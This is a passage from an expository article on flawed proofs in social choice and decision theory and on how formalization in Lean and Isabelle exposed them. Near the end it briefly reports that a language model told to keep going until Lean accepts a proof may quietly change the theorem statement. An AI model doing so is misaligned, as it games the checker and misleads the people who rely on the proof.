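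Formalizing the proofs in Lean also showed that none of them needed the full strength of the draft's assumption that voters rank the candidates without ties. Most needed only that no voter prefers both a to b and b to a. The exception was the proof that a candidate cannot win if every voter prefers the same other candidate, which needed each voter's preferences to contain no cycles.

Holliday and Pacuit had ruled out ties for a reason, which was to give "the strength of a majority" a single natural meaning. Split Cycle depends on this notion. One candidate defeats another if a majority prefers the first, and this majority is stronger than the weakest one in every cycle that contains them both. Candidates whom nobody defeats win. With ties, there are at least two ways to measure a majority of a over b:

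- Margin: the number of voters who prefer a to b, minus the number who prefer b to a.
- Winning votes: the number of voters who prefer a to b.

If no voter submits a tie, the two measures put majorities in the same order, because every voter who is not for a is for b. With ties they can elect different people. Suppose nine voters submit these ballots:

- three rank a first, then b, then c
- one ranks b first, then c, then a
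- three tie b and c for first place and put a last
- two rank c first, then a, then b

| Majority | For | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| b over c | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| c over a | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The three majorities form a cycle. By margins, a's majority over b is the weakest, so no candidate defeats b, and b wins. By winning votes, b's majority over c is the weakest, so c wins. A proof about Split Cycle that uses one measure may not hold for the other. Holliday and colleagues suggest identifying which properties of "stronger" each proof uses and assuming only those, so that one proof would cover every measure with those properties.

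The paper defines winning votes in prose, outside the Lean code, and the printed formula has a small error. It counts one majority as stronger than another if the first has at least as many votes as the second, which makes every majority stronger than itself. The definition should require strictly more votes.

Instant Runoff has a similar ambiguity even without tied ballots. The method repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first-place votes until one is left, but two candidates may tie for the fewest. Holliday and colleagues mention two versions. In one, a candidate wins if some order of removing the tied candidates leaves that candidate as the last one. The other removes all the tied candidates at once, unless that would remove everybody, in which case they all win. Suppose four voters rank a first, three rank b, then c, then a, and three rank c, then b, then a. Removing b first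 gives c a 6–4 win over a, and removing c first gives b the same win, so b and c both win under the first version. The second version removes b and c together, so a wins alone.

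## Published claims that turned out false and proofs that had to be replaced

Most of the defects described so far have simple repairs, such as an extra case, an extra condition or a corrected definition. The errors in this section are more serious. One paper on voting by lottery contained a proof that nobody could easily repair, so a different and much harder proof replaced it. In another paper, the axioms meant to single out one decision rule contradict each other. A well-known paper on quantum games presents a move as beating every classical opponent, but a simple reply defeats it. Researchers using a proof assistant found the first and third errors, and a human reader found the second.

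### Random dictatorship with tied ballots

A social decision scheme is a voting rule that turns a profile of voters' rankings into a lottery over the alternatives. Allan Gibbard showed in 1977 that if nobody submits ties, any scheme that is strategyproof and never elects an alternative that every voter ranks below the same other one must pick a dictator at random. The only such scheme that treats voters alike is random dictatorship, which draws each voter with equal probability and elects the drawn voter's favourite.

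A voter who ties several alternatives for first place has no single favourite, so random dictatorship has to be extended to cover such ballots. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, claimed that with at least four voters and four alternatives, no extension has all of these properties:

- Anonymity and neutrality: the names of the voters and of the alternatives make no difference.
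- Efficiency: no other lottery is at least as good for every voter and better for some voter.
- Strategyproofness: no voter can get a better lottery by submitting a false ballot.

A ballot does not show how strongly a voter prefers one alternative to another, so a lottery counts as better for the voter here only if it has a higher expected utility under every utility function that fits the ballot. For someone who ranks a above b above c, a lottery with a two-thirds chance of a and a one-third chance of c is neither better nor worse than b for certain. A lie therefore counts as profitable only if it raises the voter's expected utility under all these utility functions.

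The proof starts with the case of exactly four voters and four alternatives and works through thirteen profiles. The last two profiles differ only in the fourth voter's ballot.

| Voter | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | c, then a and b tied, then d |
| 2 | b, then a and c tied, then d |
| 3 | a, then d, then b and c tied |
| 4, honest | b, then c, then a, then d |
| 4, false | b and c tied, then a, then d |

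If voter 4 is honest, every voter has a single favourite, so the scheme has to follow random dictatorship. It elects b with probability 1/2, a with probability 1/4 and c with probability 1/4. If voter 4 instead reports a tie between b and c, the scheme elects each of them with probability 1/2, by the earlier steps. Voter 4 prefers c to a and so gains by lying, which contradicts strategyproofness.

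The last paragraph of the proof extends the result to larger elections. If a suitable scheme existed for five voters, one could apply it to any four-voter profile by adding a fifth voter who ranks all alternatives equally. According to the paper, the resulting four-voter scheme inherits anonymity, neutrality, efficiency and strategyproofness, which contradicts the first part of the proof.

But the first part also relies on the scheme extending random dictatorship, and the last paragraph never shows that the new scheme does. The new scheme doesn't have to, because the fifth voter has no favourite and random dictatorship places no restriction on a profile that includes such a voter. The five-voter scheme could elect b or c with probability 1/2 each whether or not voter 4 is honest, and then there is no contradiction. Replacing each voter with a group of identical voters doesn't obviously help,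 since strategyproofness limits only what one voter can gain by lying alone.

Manuel Eberl was formalizing a related theorem in Isabelle at the time. In *Verifying Randomised Social Choice*, he says that his work uncovered a "serious flaw" in a second peer-reviewed paper. This is very probably the flaw just described, since Eberl's own lemma about adding indifferent voters lists the same four properties, but not random dictatorship. Brandl and colleagues published the article in *Economics Letters* in 2016. The journal then printed a *Corrigendum to "The impossibility of extending random dictatorship to weak preferences"*, whose identifier dates from June of that year.

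### The theorem that took its place

The proof was hard to repair, but a stronger theorem made it unnecessary. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016), in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, showed that with at least four voters and four alternatives, no scheme is anonymous, neutral, efficient and strategyproof. This theorem doesn't involve random dictatorship, so the argument with indifferent voters is sound. The older theorem is therefore true even though its original proof was wrong, because if no scheme has these properties, no extension of random dictatorship has them.

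The new proof is harder because it can't use random dictatorship to settle what happens in any profile. Eberl's co-authors found it by computer, in four steps:

1. For each profile R and alternative x, introduce an unknown number for the probability that the scheme elects x in R.
2. Write the four properties as linear equations and inequalities in these unknowns, joined by "and", "or" and "not".
3. Choose a small set of profiles. Four voters and four alternatives allow 31,640,625 profiles, or 471,956 if one ignores differences in names. A heuristic search found 47 that were enough.
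4. Give the conditions for these profiles to an SMT solver, which reports that no numbers satisfy them all.

One profile in the older proof shows how such conditions restrict a scheme. Voter 1 ranks a and c, tied, above b and d, also tied, and voter 2 has the reverse ballot. Voter 3 ties a and d, then ranks b, then c. Voter 4 ties b and c, then ranks a, then d. Swapping a with b and c with d produces the same four ballots, held by different voters. By anonymity and neutrality, a and b must therefore be equally likely to win, and so must c and d. If c and d had any chance, a coin toss between a and b would be better for voters 3 and 4 and no worse for voters 1 and 2, so efficiency requires the coin toss.

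The solver's answer was not a proof that people could check. An unverified Java program had generated the conditions, and a mistake in it could have produced a contradiction that the four properties do not imply. Eberl derived the conditions from the definitions in Isabelle and turned the solver's contradiction, which used 94 non-trivial conditions, into a structured proof, so nobody has to trust the Java program or the solver anymore. He and his co-authors also printed a version for human readers, which they call tedious to check. In *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2025), Brandt reported a much simpler proof that takes 2 pages instead of 14. It is still unknown whether the theorem needs neutrality.

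### Four axioms that no ranking satisfies

People often have to choose between actions without knowing how likely the possible results are. They then need a way to compare sets of outcomes. The min-max rule compares the worst outcome in each set and, if these are the same, the best. The four axioms that Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu published in 2000 were meant to single out this rule:

- Simple dominance: if x is better than y, then {x} is better than {x, y}, and {x, y} is better than {y}.
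- Simple uncertainty aversion: if x is better than y and y is better than z, then {y} is better than {x, z}.
- Simple top monotonicity: replacing the better outcome in a pair with one that is better still improves the pair.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then adding the same new outcome to both does not make B better than A.

The min-max rule violates independence. With prizes of $1, $2, $3 and $4, the rule ranks {3} above {2, 4} because its worst prize is higher. Adding the $1 prize to both sets gives {1, 3} and {1, 2, 4}. These have the same worst prize, but the second has a higher top prize, so the rule reverses its ranking. According to Kerber and colleagues, Arlegi's 2003 counterexample had five outcomes.

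A counterexample to one rule leaves open whether some other rule meets the four axioms. Geist and Endriss, in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, found that none does if there are at least four outcomes. The same four prizes are enough for a proof:

1. By uncertainty aversion, {3} is better than {2, 4}. By independence, {1, 3} is then at least as good as {1, 2, 4}.
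2. By dominance, {1, 2} is better than {1}. By independence, {1, 2, 4} is then at least as good as {1, 4}.
3. By top monotonicity, {1, 4} is better than {1, 3}.

Together these imply that {1, 3} is better than itself. The proof is short, but no one seems to have found it in the eleven years between the original paper and the search. Any correct characterization of the min-max rule must weaken or drop independence, since the rule meets the other three axioms.

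Geist and Endriss found 84 impossibility theorems, including this one, by using a SAT solver to test about a million combinations of 20 axioms from the literature for up to eight objects. They kept only the minimal results, where dropping an axiom or using fewer objects would remove the contradiction. The search also rediscovered the first theorem in this field, Kannai and Peleg's 1984 result that independence conflicts with a stronger form of dominance once there are six objects.

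Geist and Endriss also needed a way to extend each result to larger numbers of objects. The random-dictatorship proof failed at this kind of step. Tang and Lin had proved a separate lemma for each theorem they checked, but Geist and Endriss proved one general theorem about which axioms still hold when objects are removed.

Suppose a ranking of the sets formed from ten objects satisfies certain axioms, and we delete six of the objects and every set that contains any of them. An axiom about all objects and all sets still holds, because there are now fewer of each. An axiom that requires some object to exist may fail, because that object may have been deleted. For example, "there are at least three objects" becomes false if enough objects are deleted. Geist and Endriss allow such a requirement only if the object has to belong to a set that the axiom already refers to, because if that set survives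 the deletion, so do all its members. For axioms of this form, a ranking for ten objects would give one for four, so an impossibility for four objects rules out a ranking for ten.

The condition depends only on how an axiom is written, so one can check it without knowing anything about rankings. All 20 axioms satisfy it. Geist and Endriss could not express neutrality in their formal language, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

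### The quantum Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

*Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies* (Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein, 1999) describes a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player receives one of two entangled quantum bits and performs an operation on it. A device then measures both bits and assigns payoffs as if the results were the players' choices. Two angles, θ and φ, describe each operation. If both players set φ to 0, the game is equivalent to the ordinary one, and a player who chooses θ cooperates with probability cos²(θ/2). Eisert and colleagues therefore call the operations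 with φ = 0 classical.

They then considered an unfair game in which Alice can use any of these operations and Bob can use only the classical ones. They claimed that a "miracle move", θ = φ = π/2, gives Alice at least 3 and Bob at most 1/2, whatever Bob does.

Bordg and He (2019), in *Comment on "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies"*, showed that this is false. With the bits fully entangled, the payoffs when Alice plays the miracle move are:

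- Alice: 3 − 2 sin θ
- Bob: (1 + sin θ)/2

Bob's angle θ lies between 0 and π, so sin θ is never negative. Alice's payoff is therefore at most 3, but the paper claimed it was at least 3.

| Bob's move | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (θ = 0) | 3 | 1/2 |
| Halfway (θ = π/2) | 1 | 1 |
| Defect (θ = π) | 3 | 1/2 |

Bob's best reply is the halfway move, which gives both players the payoff from mutual defection. Eisert and colleagues also wrote that always playing the miracle move in a repeated game "certainly outperforms tit-for-tat". But Bob can hold Alice to 1 in every round, while two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and get 3 each.

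The mistake was probably a sign error. Bordg and He found that a 2002 introduction to quantum games by Flitney and Abbott repeats the claim and gives the payoffs as 3 + 2 sin θ and (1 − sin θ)/2. These are the correct formulas with the sign of sin θ reversed, and they lead to exactly the bounds that Eisert and colleagues claimed. The claim appeared again in *The Generalized Quantization Schemes for Games and its Application to Quantum Information* (2010), which states that the quantum player does better for every θ.

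The claim that the miracle move guarantees Alice 3 against a classical player is false under the definition of "classical" that Eisert and colleagues gave, but true under a narrower one. If Bob can only cooperate, defect or toss an ordinary coin to decide between them, Alice gets 3 whether he cooperates or defects. Eisert and colleagues' definition also includes the halfway move, which leads to cooperation half the time when both players are classical. Flitney and Abbott (2003), in *Advantage of a quantum player over a classical one*, point out that such moves match coin tosses only if both players use them, so the halfway move has different effects against a quantum player.

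Bordg and He conclude that the miracle move gives no advantage. This is fair if Bob can make the halfway move, but quantum moves can still help Alice. If she chooses θ = 0 and an angle φ with sin²φ = 3/7, she gets 15/7, or about 2.14, against every move Bob is allowed. The most she could guarantee herself in the ordinary game is 1.

Bordg and He found the error while working in Isabelle, and *Certified Quantum Computation in Isabelle/HOL* (2020) also reports it. Paulson (2020), in *Errors discovered as a result of formalization*, called it significant because the 1999 paper had nearly a thousand citations.

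Human readers had found a different error in the same paper much earlier. The paper's main result was that if both players can use quantum moves, the game has a unique equilibrium in which each gets 3, so the dilemma disappears. Eisert and colleagues considered only operations with two angles and said that this was sufficient. Benjamin and Hayden (2001) showed in *Comment on "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies"* that it is not. A general operation has three angles, and if players can use all of them, no pair of definite moves is an equilibrium. Each player wants to be the only one who defects, and whatever one plays, the other has a reply that undoes that move and produces the result they want.

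### How the corrections compare

| | Random dictatorship | Min-max rule | Miracle move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by | Eberl, using Isabelle | Arlegi, a human reader | Bordg and He, using Isabelle |
| Main conclusion | True | False | False as stated |
| Replacement | A stronger theorem | An impossibility theorem | Corrected payoffs |
| Form of correction | Corrigendum by the original authors | Later paper by another author | Comment by other authors |
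| Time until correction | Less than a year | 3 years | 20 years |

The random-dictatorship error was short-lived partly because Eberl was already working with two of the paper's three authors. The quantum paper had many more readers, two of whom published a criticism of its main result within two years. But the formula for the unfair game went uncorrected for two decades, although anyone with the definitions could have tested it by setting θ = π/2. Bordg and He had to derive the payoffs themselves, whereas later authors seem to have had little reason to doubt a result they were only reporting.

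Journals rarely publish formal corrections. On the Isabelle mailing list, Paulson thought that another error exposed by a proof assistant might be the first to lead to a published correction in the journal where it had appeared. Eberl replied with a link to an item in *Economics Letters*, apparently the random-dictatorship corrigendum. He added that most of the mistakes he finds are too minor for anyone to publish a correction.

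Human readers also continue to find false theorems, as Julian Blau did in 1957 with the original version of Arrow's theorem. In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample, apparently found without a proof assistant, to the first theorem in a 2007 paper by William Zame. Zame's paper is about how to rank infinite sequences of utilities, with one utility per generation, while treating the generations equally. The paper's other results, which form its core, do not depend on the false theorem.

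## Unstated axioms in theorems on utility and probability

Many theorems in decision theory start from axioms about a person's preferences or beliefs and conclude that the person maximizes expected utility, or that their degrees of belief follow the laws of probability. Authors then argue that rational people would accept the axioms and so must do the same. If the proof also uses an unstated axiom, this argument is incomplete, because a reader may accept all the stated axioms and reject the unstated one.

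### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known theorem of this kind comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It concerns lotteries, which give each outcome in a finite, non-empty set a probability. To mix two lotteries p and q with weight α, one plays p with probability α and q otherwise. The mixture is written αp + (1 − α)q. In its modern form, the theorem has four axioms:

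- Completeness and transitivity: the person's preferences rank all the lotteries, possibly with ties (some philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness).
- Continuity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
- Independence: for any r and any α above 0 and up to 1, p is at least as good as q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r.

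A person's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that the person ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of its zero and its unit. The harder half of the proof constructs u:

1. Since there are finitely many outcomes, one is best and one is worst. If these two are equally good, the person is indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant u will do.
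2. Otherwise, by continuity, each outcome x is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and worst outcomes. Let u(x) be the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, a higher chance of the best outcome is always better, so there is only one such number.
3. In any lottery, replace each outcome x with its equivalent from step 2. By independence, each replacement leaves the person indifferent. The result is a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and its chance of the best outcome is the expected value of u.

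### An axiom hidden in an equals sign

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book never states the independence axiom, and neither does its third edition of 1953. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) explains how they managed without it. Their "utilities" at first correspond to indifference classes rather than numbers, and each class contains all the lotteries that a person finds equally good. The book's axioms are about mixing these classes, and two lotteries in the same class share one symbol.

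Suppose a traveller will go either to the sea (A) or to the mountains (B). She likes them equally but wants to know in advance, so that she can pack. She values a lottery that gives A with probability p, and B otherwise, at

V(p) = p² + (1 − p)².

Her ranking is complete and transitive because V gives every lottery a number, and continuous because V has no jumps. But it violates independence. A and B both have the value 1, so she is indifferent between them. By independence, mixing A evenly with B should then be as good as mixing B evenly with B. The first mixture is a coin toss worth 0.5, while the second is B for certain, worth 1.

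In the book's notation, A and B have the same utility, u. The coin toss and the even mixture of B with itself then both have the utility ½u + ½u, so they must be equally good. Writing A = B therefore rules out the traveller's preferences, although nobody has stated an axiom against them.

An operation on objects carries over to classes of equivalent objects only if replacing an object with an equivalent one never changes the class of the result. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility to physical quantities such as mass. Replacing an object on a scale with another of the same mass does not change the total. Fishburn and Wakker point out that this is a well-established empirical fact about masses, whereas experiments have often found people violating the corresponding condition for lotteries.

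The traveller is an imperfect example because she also violates one of the book's printed conditions, that a mixture of a better and a worse lottery must rank between the two. She values a 40% chance of A at 0.52 and A for certain at 1. Mixing them with weights of 5/6 and 1/6 gives a 50% chance of A, which she values at 0.5, less than either lottery.

With three outcomes, there are preferences that only the equals sign excludes. Let b and m be the probabilities of the best and middle outcomes, and suppose a person ranks lotteries by

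W = (b + m) / (1 + m).

The middle outcome for certain has W = 1/2, as does a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes. Mixing each evenly with the best outcome gives 2/3 for the middle outcome and 3/4 for the coin toss, so independence fails. But a mixture always ranks between its ingredients, because its numerator and denominator in W are averages of theirs, and the denominator is never zero.

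W is also a counterexample to Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage's 1948 claim that this kind of betweenness is enough for expected utility. Paul Samuelson persuaded Savage by letter in 1950 that it isn't.

Human readers found the hidden axiom. Norman Dalkey stated it in 1949, but few people noticed. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit versions in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, and Edmond Malinvaud's explanation in 1952 ended the confusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied in their 1953 preface that their choice of operations already covered the substance of the axiom. They were right in that their analysis is mathematically correct, as Fishburn and Wakker stress. But people choose between lotteries, not between indifference classes, so a reader needs axioms about lotteries to judge whether the theorem applies to someone.

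Whether a proof assistant would have revealed the omission depends on where the user started. A user who defined lotteries first and then tried to define mixing on indifference classes would have to prove, in either Lean or Isabelle, that equivalent lotteries give equivalent mixtures. This is the independence condition for indifferent lotteries, which the other axioms don't imply. But a user who followed the book and started from an abstract set of utilities with a mixing operation would not have to prove it.

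### What the formal versions had to state

Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, proved the theorem in Isabelle. They start from lotteries and treat indifference as a relation between them, so independence appears as an explicit assumption. Some other conditions that textbooks pass over quickly also had to appear:

- Outcomes: the set of outcomes is finite and non-empty. The proof needs this to find a best and a worst outcome. Parsert and Kaliszyk add the condition only after a long series of lemmas that hold without it.
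- Supports: the support of a lottery is the set of outcomes with positive probability. Isabelle allows infinite supports, so the lemma on the expected value of a mixture assumes that both supports are finite.
- Mixtures: the weight α in the independence axiom is above 0. If α were 0, both mixtures would simply be r, and the axiom would make every lottery at least as good as every other.

The condition on supports, or something like it, is necessary. Take a lottery that pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each prize adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. By convention, Isabelle assigns 0 to a real-valued expectation that doesn't exist as a finite number. Mixing this lottery evenly with a guaranteed $10 should give ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 by the usual formula, but Isabelle's expected value for the mixture is again 0.

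Parsert and Kaliszyk also prove a lemma that they say is "never mentioned in literature anywhere". The independence axiom lets us replace the first ingredient of a mixture, and the lemma lets us replace the second with an equally good one. A human reader swaps the ingredients and their weights without noticing that this is a step.

Li (2025) followed with a Lean version in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, which also assumes a finite, non-empty set of outcomes. Every mixture comes with a proof that its weight lies between 0 and 1. Li splits independence into one axiom for strict preference and one for indifference and proves that together they are equivalent to the usual single axiom.

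However, the printed continuity axiom contradicts independence whenever some p is better than some r. The axiom applies when p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is better than r. It requires one mixture of p and r to be better than q and another to be worse, with both weights strictly between 0 and 1. If q is p itself, some such mixture must be better than p. But p is better than r, so by independence, replacing r with p improves the mixture, and the result is p. So p is better than the mixture, which is a contradiction.

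It follows that no lottery can be better than another, so the axioms as printed describe only a person who is indifferent between all lotteries. A constant utility function represents that person's preferences, which makes the theorem true but almost trivial. Requiring q to be strictly worse than p and strictly better than r, as in the paper's numerical example, fixes the problem. Parsert and Kaliszyk avoid it by requiring a mixture exactly as good as q and allowing the weights 0 and 1. Li describes excluding those two weights as a way to avoid boundary cases.

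A definition can also change what "expected utility" means. Li, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, use Lean to connect expected utility with the idea that people settle for options above some threshold. They define their own integral, which is 0 unless the utility function is, or is close to, a step from 0 to 1. If it is only close, the definition adds a correction proportional to the length of the range. In one of their examples, utility is always 0.2 or 0.8, but the integral used as its expected value is between 2 and 3. Their theorems about this integral are therefore not about expected utility in the ordinary sense.

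In *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026) study when a person's ranking of options with several attributes, such as the size and location of a flat, amounts to adding up a score for each attribute. Their Lean version of a theorem by Wakker assumes the hardest part of the construction as a named hypothesis. While working on a related uniqueness result, they found that one of their definitions was too strong. It required the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes to equal any amount one might prescribe, which failed even in a very simple model.

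Their main claim is that several other axioms don't imply a cancellation condition: if (a, q) ties with (f, x), and (f, p) ties with (b, q), then (a, p) ties with (b, x). They offer a model that is supposed to satisfy those axioms and violate the condition. But the model ranks options by a sum of scores, and every such ranking satisfies the condition. If a + q = f + x and f + p = b + q, then adding the equations and cancelling f and q gives a + p = b + x. The Lean theorem they cite appears to prove instead that the model has no sufficiently fine grid of a certain kind.

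### Debreu's continuous utility function

Readers found the problems in the next four results without using proof assistants. Only a special case of the first result has been formalized, and no formalization of the other three seems to have been published.

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu gave conditions under which a ranking has a continuous utility function, one that never jumps when the alternative changes slightly. One can get such a function by finding a utility function that may have jumps and then removing them. The lemma that allows the jumps to be removed is true, but Debreu's 1954 proof of it was wrong. He published a correct proof in 1964.

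The obvious way to remove jumps from a utility function, sliding the upper part of the scale down until each gap closes, can fail. Suppose the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, with larger ones better. List all the fractions in this range, and let u(x) be the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which the nth fraction on the list is at most x. This is a utility function, because there is a fraction between any two numbers, but it jumps at every fraction. Closing the gaps means subtracting from u(x) all the jumps up to x. Since u(x) is the sum of those jumps, every alternative ends up with a utility of 0. Yet a continuous utility function exists here, since x itself is one. A correct proof has to stretch the scale in some places while closing gaps in others.

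Li, Tsetlin and Wang prove in Lean that a continuous utility function exists for rankings that have no best or worst alternative, have another alternative between any two, and contain a countable dense set of alternatives. The proof matches this countable set with the fractions, which leaves no gaps in the utility scale, so it doesn't need the lemma that Debreu got wrong. It doesn't cover a ranking of whole-dollar amounts, for example, because nothing lies between $1 and $2.

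### Savage's bounded utilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. In 1954 Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts. An act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and Savage counts every such assignment as an act, however strange. Fishburn showed in 1970 that Savage's seven axioms force utility to be bounded, so there is some number that no outcome's utility exceeds. The argument for an upper limit goes as follows:

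1. Suppose there is no upper limit. Savage's axioms allow one to divide the states into events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Let f be an act that gives an outcome worth at least 2 in the first event, at least 4 in the second, at least 8 in the third, and so on. Each event adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so f is better than any single outcome for certain.
2. Let g be the same act with a better outcome in the first event. Then g is better than f.
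3. By Savage's seventh axiom, if f is at least as good as each outcome that g might produce, then f is at least as good as g. By step 1, f meets this condition, which contradicts step 2.

Savage's representation theorem is still true, but it applies to fewer people than one would expect from its axioms. Someone who thinks that each additional life saved is worth as much as the last, without limit, must violate at least one of them. The unboundedly valuable act in step 1 causes the problem, so one repair is to consider only acts with finitely many possible outcomes. The seventh axiom is then unnecessary, and utility can be unbounded. Wakker published a less drastic repair in 1993, which allows many acts with infinitely many outcomes as long as their expected utility is finite. The problem doesn't arise in Parsert and Kaliszyk's theorem, because its set of outcomes is finite and any utility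 function on a finite set is bounded.

### Cox's derivation of probability

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox argued that any sensible system for measuring degrees of belief is probability theory, possibly on a different scale. His two main requirements are that belief in "not A" depends only on belief in A, and that belief in "A and B" depends only on belief in B and on belief in A given B. For example, a person who always reports the square of a probability satisfies both requirements, and taking square roots recovers the probabilities.

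Let F be the function that combines the two beliefs in the second requirement. Take three propositions, A, B and C. Let x be the belief in A given B and C, y the belief in B given C, and z the belief in C. There are two ways to calculate the belief that all three are true:

- Combine B with C first, which gives F(y, z), and then bring in A, which gives F(x, F(y, z)).
- Combine A with B first, which gives F(x, y), and then bring in C, which gives F(F(x, y), z).

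The results must be equal. If this equation holds for all numbers x, y and z in the range, and F is smooth and increasing, then F is multiplication on a suitable scale. This gives the product rule of probability.

The argument is flawed because it establishes the equation only for numbers that occur as someone's beliefs in three such propositions, not for all numbers. A person who thinks only about one roll of a die has 64 propositions to consider, and so only finitely many degrees of belief. Between those values, F need not satisfy the equation. In 1999, Joseph Halpern published a counterexample with finitely many possible worlds, in which the beliefs meet Cox's requirements but no change of scale turns them into probabilities.

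The usual repair is a density assumption, which Jeff Paris included in a 1994 version of Cox's theorem. It requires that for any three numbers between 0 and 1, some propositions have beliefs x, y and z arbitrarily close to those numbers. This makes the proof work but excludes every finite set of possible worlds. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern proves versions of the theorem under several sets of assumptions and calls them "all rather strong and, arguably, not natural". The objection has some force, because it is hard to see why a rational person thinking about a die must also have opinions about infinitely many other things.

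Other papers change the requirements instead. Dupré and Tipler's *The Cox Theorem* extends plausibility from propositions to unknown quantities, which allows a proof without assuming continuity or differentiability. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) drops the density assumption and Cox's requirements about "and" and "not", but still derives probabilities, which in this case are fractions. Both results support Cox's conclusion, but they start from different axioms and so don't repair his argument.

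### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 Harsanyi used the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to argue for a form of utilitarianism. If each person's preferences between lotteries and society's preferences all meet the axioms, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is, then society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant.

To find the weights, Harsanyi's proof uses, for each person, a lottery that has non-zero utility for that person and zero utility for everyone else. The existence of these lotteries is an unstated assumption, and it can fail. If Ann and Bob have exactly the same preferences, no lottery can be good for Ann and neutral for Bob. The theorem itself does not depend on this assumption, because later authors proved it using a fact from linear algebra instead: if every change that leaves all the individual utilities the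 same also leaves society's utility the same, then society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

The assumption is still needed to interpret the weights as how much each person counts, because the weights are unique only if lotteries can separate people's interests. For example, if Ann and Bob have the same utility function and society shares it, then weights of 1/2 and 1/2 fit, but so do 1 and 0, or 2 and −1.

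Harsanyi's condition also does not ensure that society gives everyone's utility a positive weight. A society that ranks lotteries by Ann's utility minus Bob's is indifferent between two lotteries whenever Ann and Bob both are, so it meets the condition even though it counts Bob's losses as gains. Stronger conditions rule this out. The table assumes finitely many outcomes.

| Condition on society | Weights that represent its preferences |
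|---|---|
| Indifferent between two lotteries if everyone is | May be negative |
| Also ranks p at least as high as q if everyone does | Can be chosen so that none is negative |
| Also ranks p above q if, in addition, someone strictly prefers p | Can be chosen so that all are positive |

Harsanyi's lotteries also have probabilities that everybody accepts. In Savage's framework each person has their own probabilities, and the theorem then needs a further condition. Suppose two men are considering a duel. For each, winning is worth 1, losing −3 and staying at home 0. If each is 90% sure that he will win, each expects 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 from fighting, so both prefer to fight. But one will win and the other will lose, so their utilities will sum to −2. A society that adds up their utilities has to forbid a duel that both want. Later authors avoid this either by assuming that everyone has the same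 probabilities, or by letting society defer to unanimous preferences only when people also agree about the probabilities.

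## Errors in the formalization itself

A proof assistant checks that a formal theorem follows from its hypotheses. To rely on the printed theorem, a reader also needs the formal statement to match the printed one, the hypotheses to be consistent, and the proof assistant to work correctly.

### Statements weaker or stronger than the printed one

A formal statement stronger than the printed one is harmless if Lean accepts its proof, because the printed theorem follows from it. If the stronger statement is false, the proof fails, and the formalizer may blame the author for an error made in translation. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean accepts its proof and nobody has a reason to recheck the statement.

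Swapping two phrases can change the meaning of a formal statement. The conclusion of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is that there is a voter v such that, in every profile P, v's top-ranked alternative wins. If "there is a voter v" and "in every profile P" are swapped, the conclusion becomes that in every profile P there is a voter v whose top-ranked alternative wins. This is also true of plurality voting, which elects the alternative with the most first places, because at least one voter always ranks the winner first. The swapped conclusion therefore doesn't imply that there is a dictator.

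Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that a language model may replace a claim with one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. A model told to continue until Lean accepts a proof can finish by changing the statement.

### Hypotheses that contradict each other

The theorem below is in the style of Lean. Suppose that there are three alternatives, one of them called a, and finitely many voters.

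```
theorem fair_rules_favour_a
    (F : Profile → Ranking)
    (h1 : Unanimity F)
    (h2 : Independence F)
    (h3 : NonDictatorship F) :
    AlwaysRanksFirst F a
```

F is a voting rule that turns every profile into a ranking, h1 to h3 are hypotheses about F, and the last line is the conclusion, that F ranks alternative a first in every profile. This conclusion is absurd, but Lean would accept a proof of the theorem. By Arrow's theorem no rule meets all three hypotheses, so the statement has no counterexample. The same hypotheses also imply that F never ranks a first. A theorem whose hypotheses can't all hold is called vacuous. In a library that already contains Arrow's theorem, the proof would take a line or two.

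In practice, a conflict between axioms is more likely to come from a small mistake. For example, the strict inequality in Li's printed continuity axiom made his axioms contradictory for anyone who prefers one lottery to another.

### The conclusion among the hypotheses

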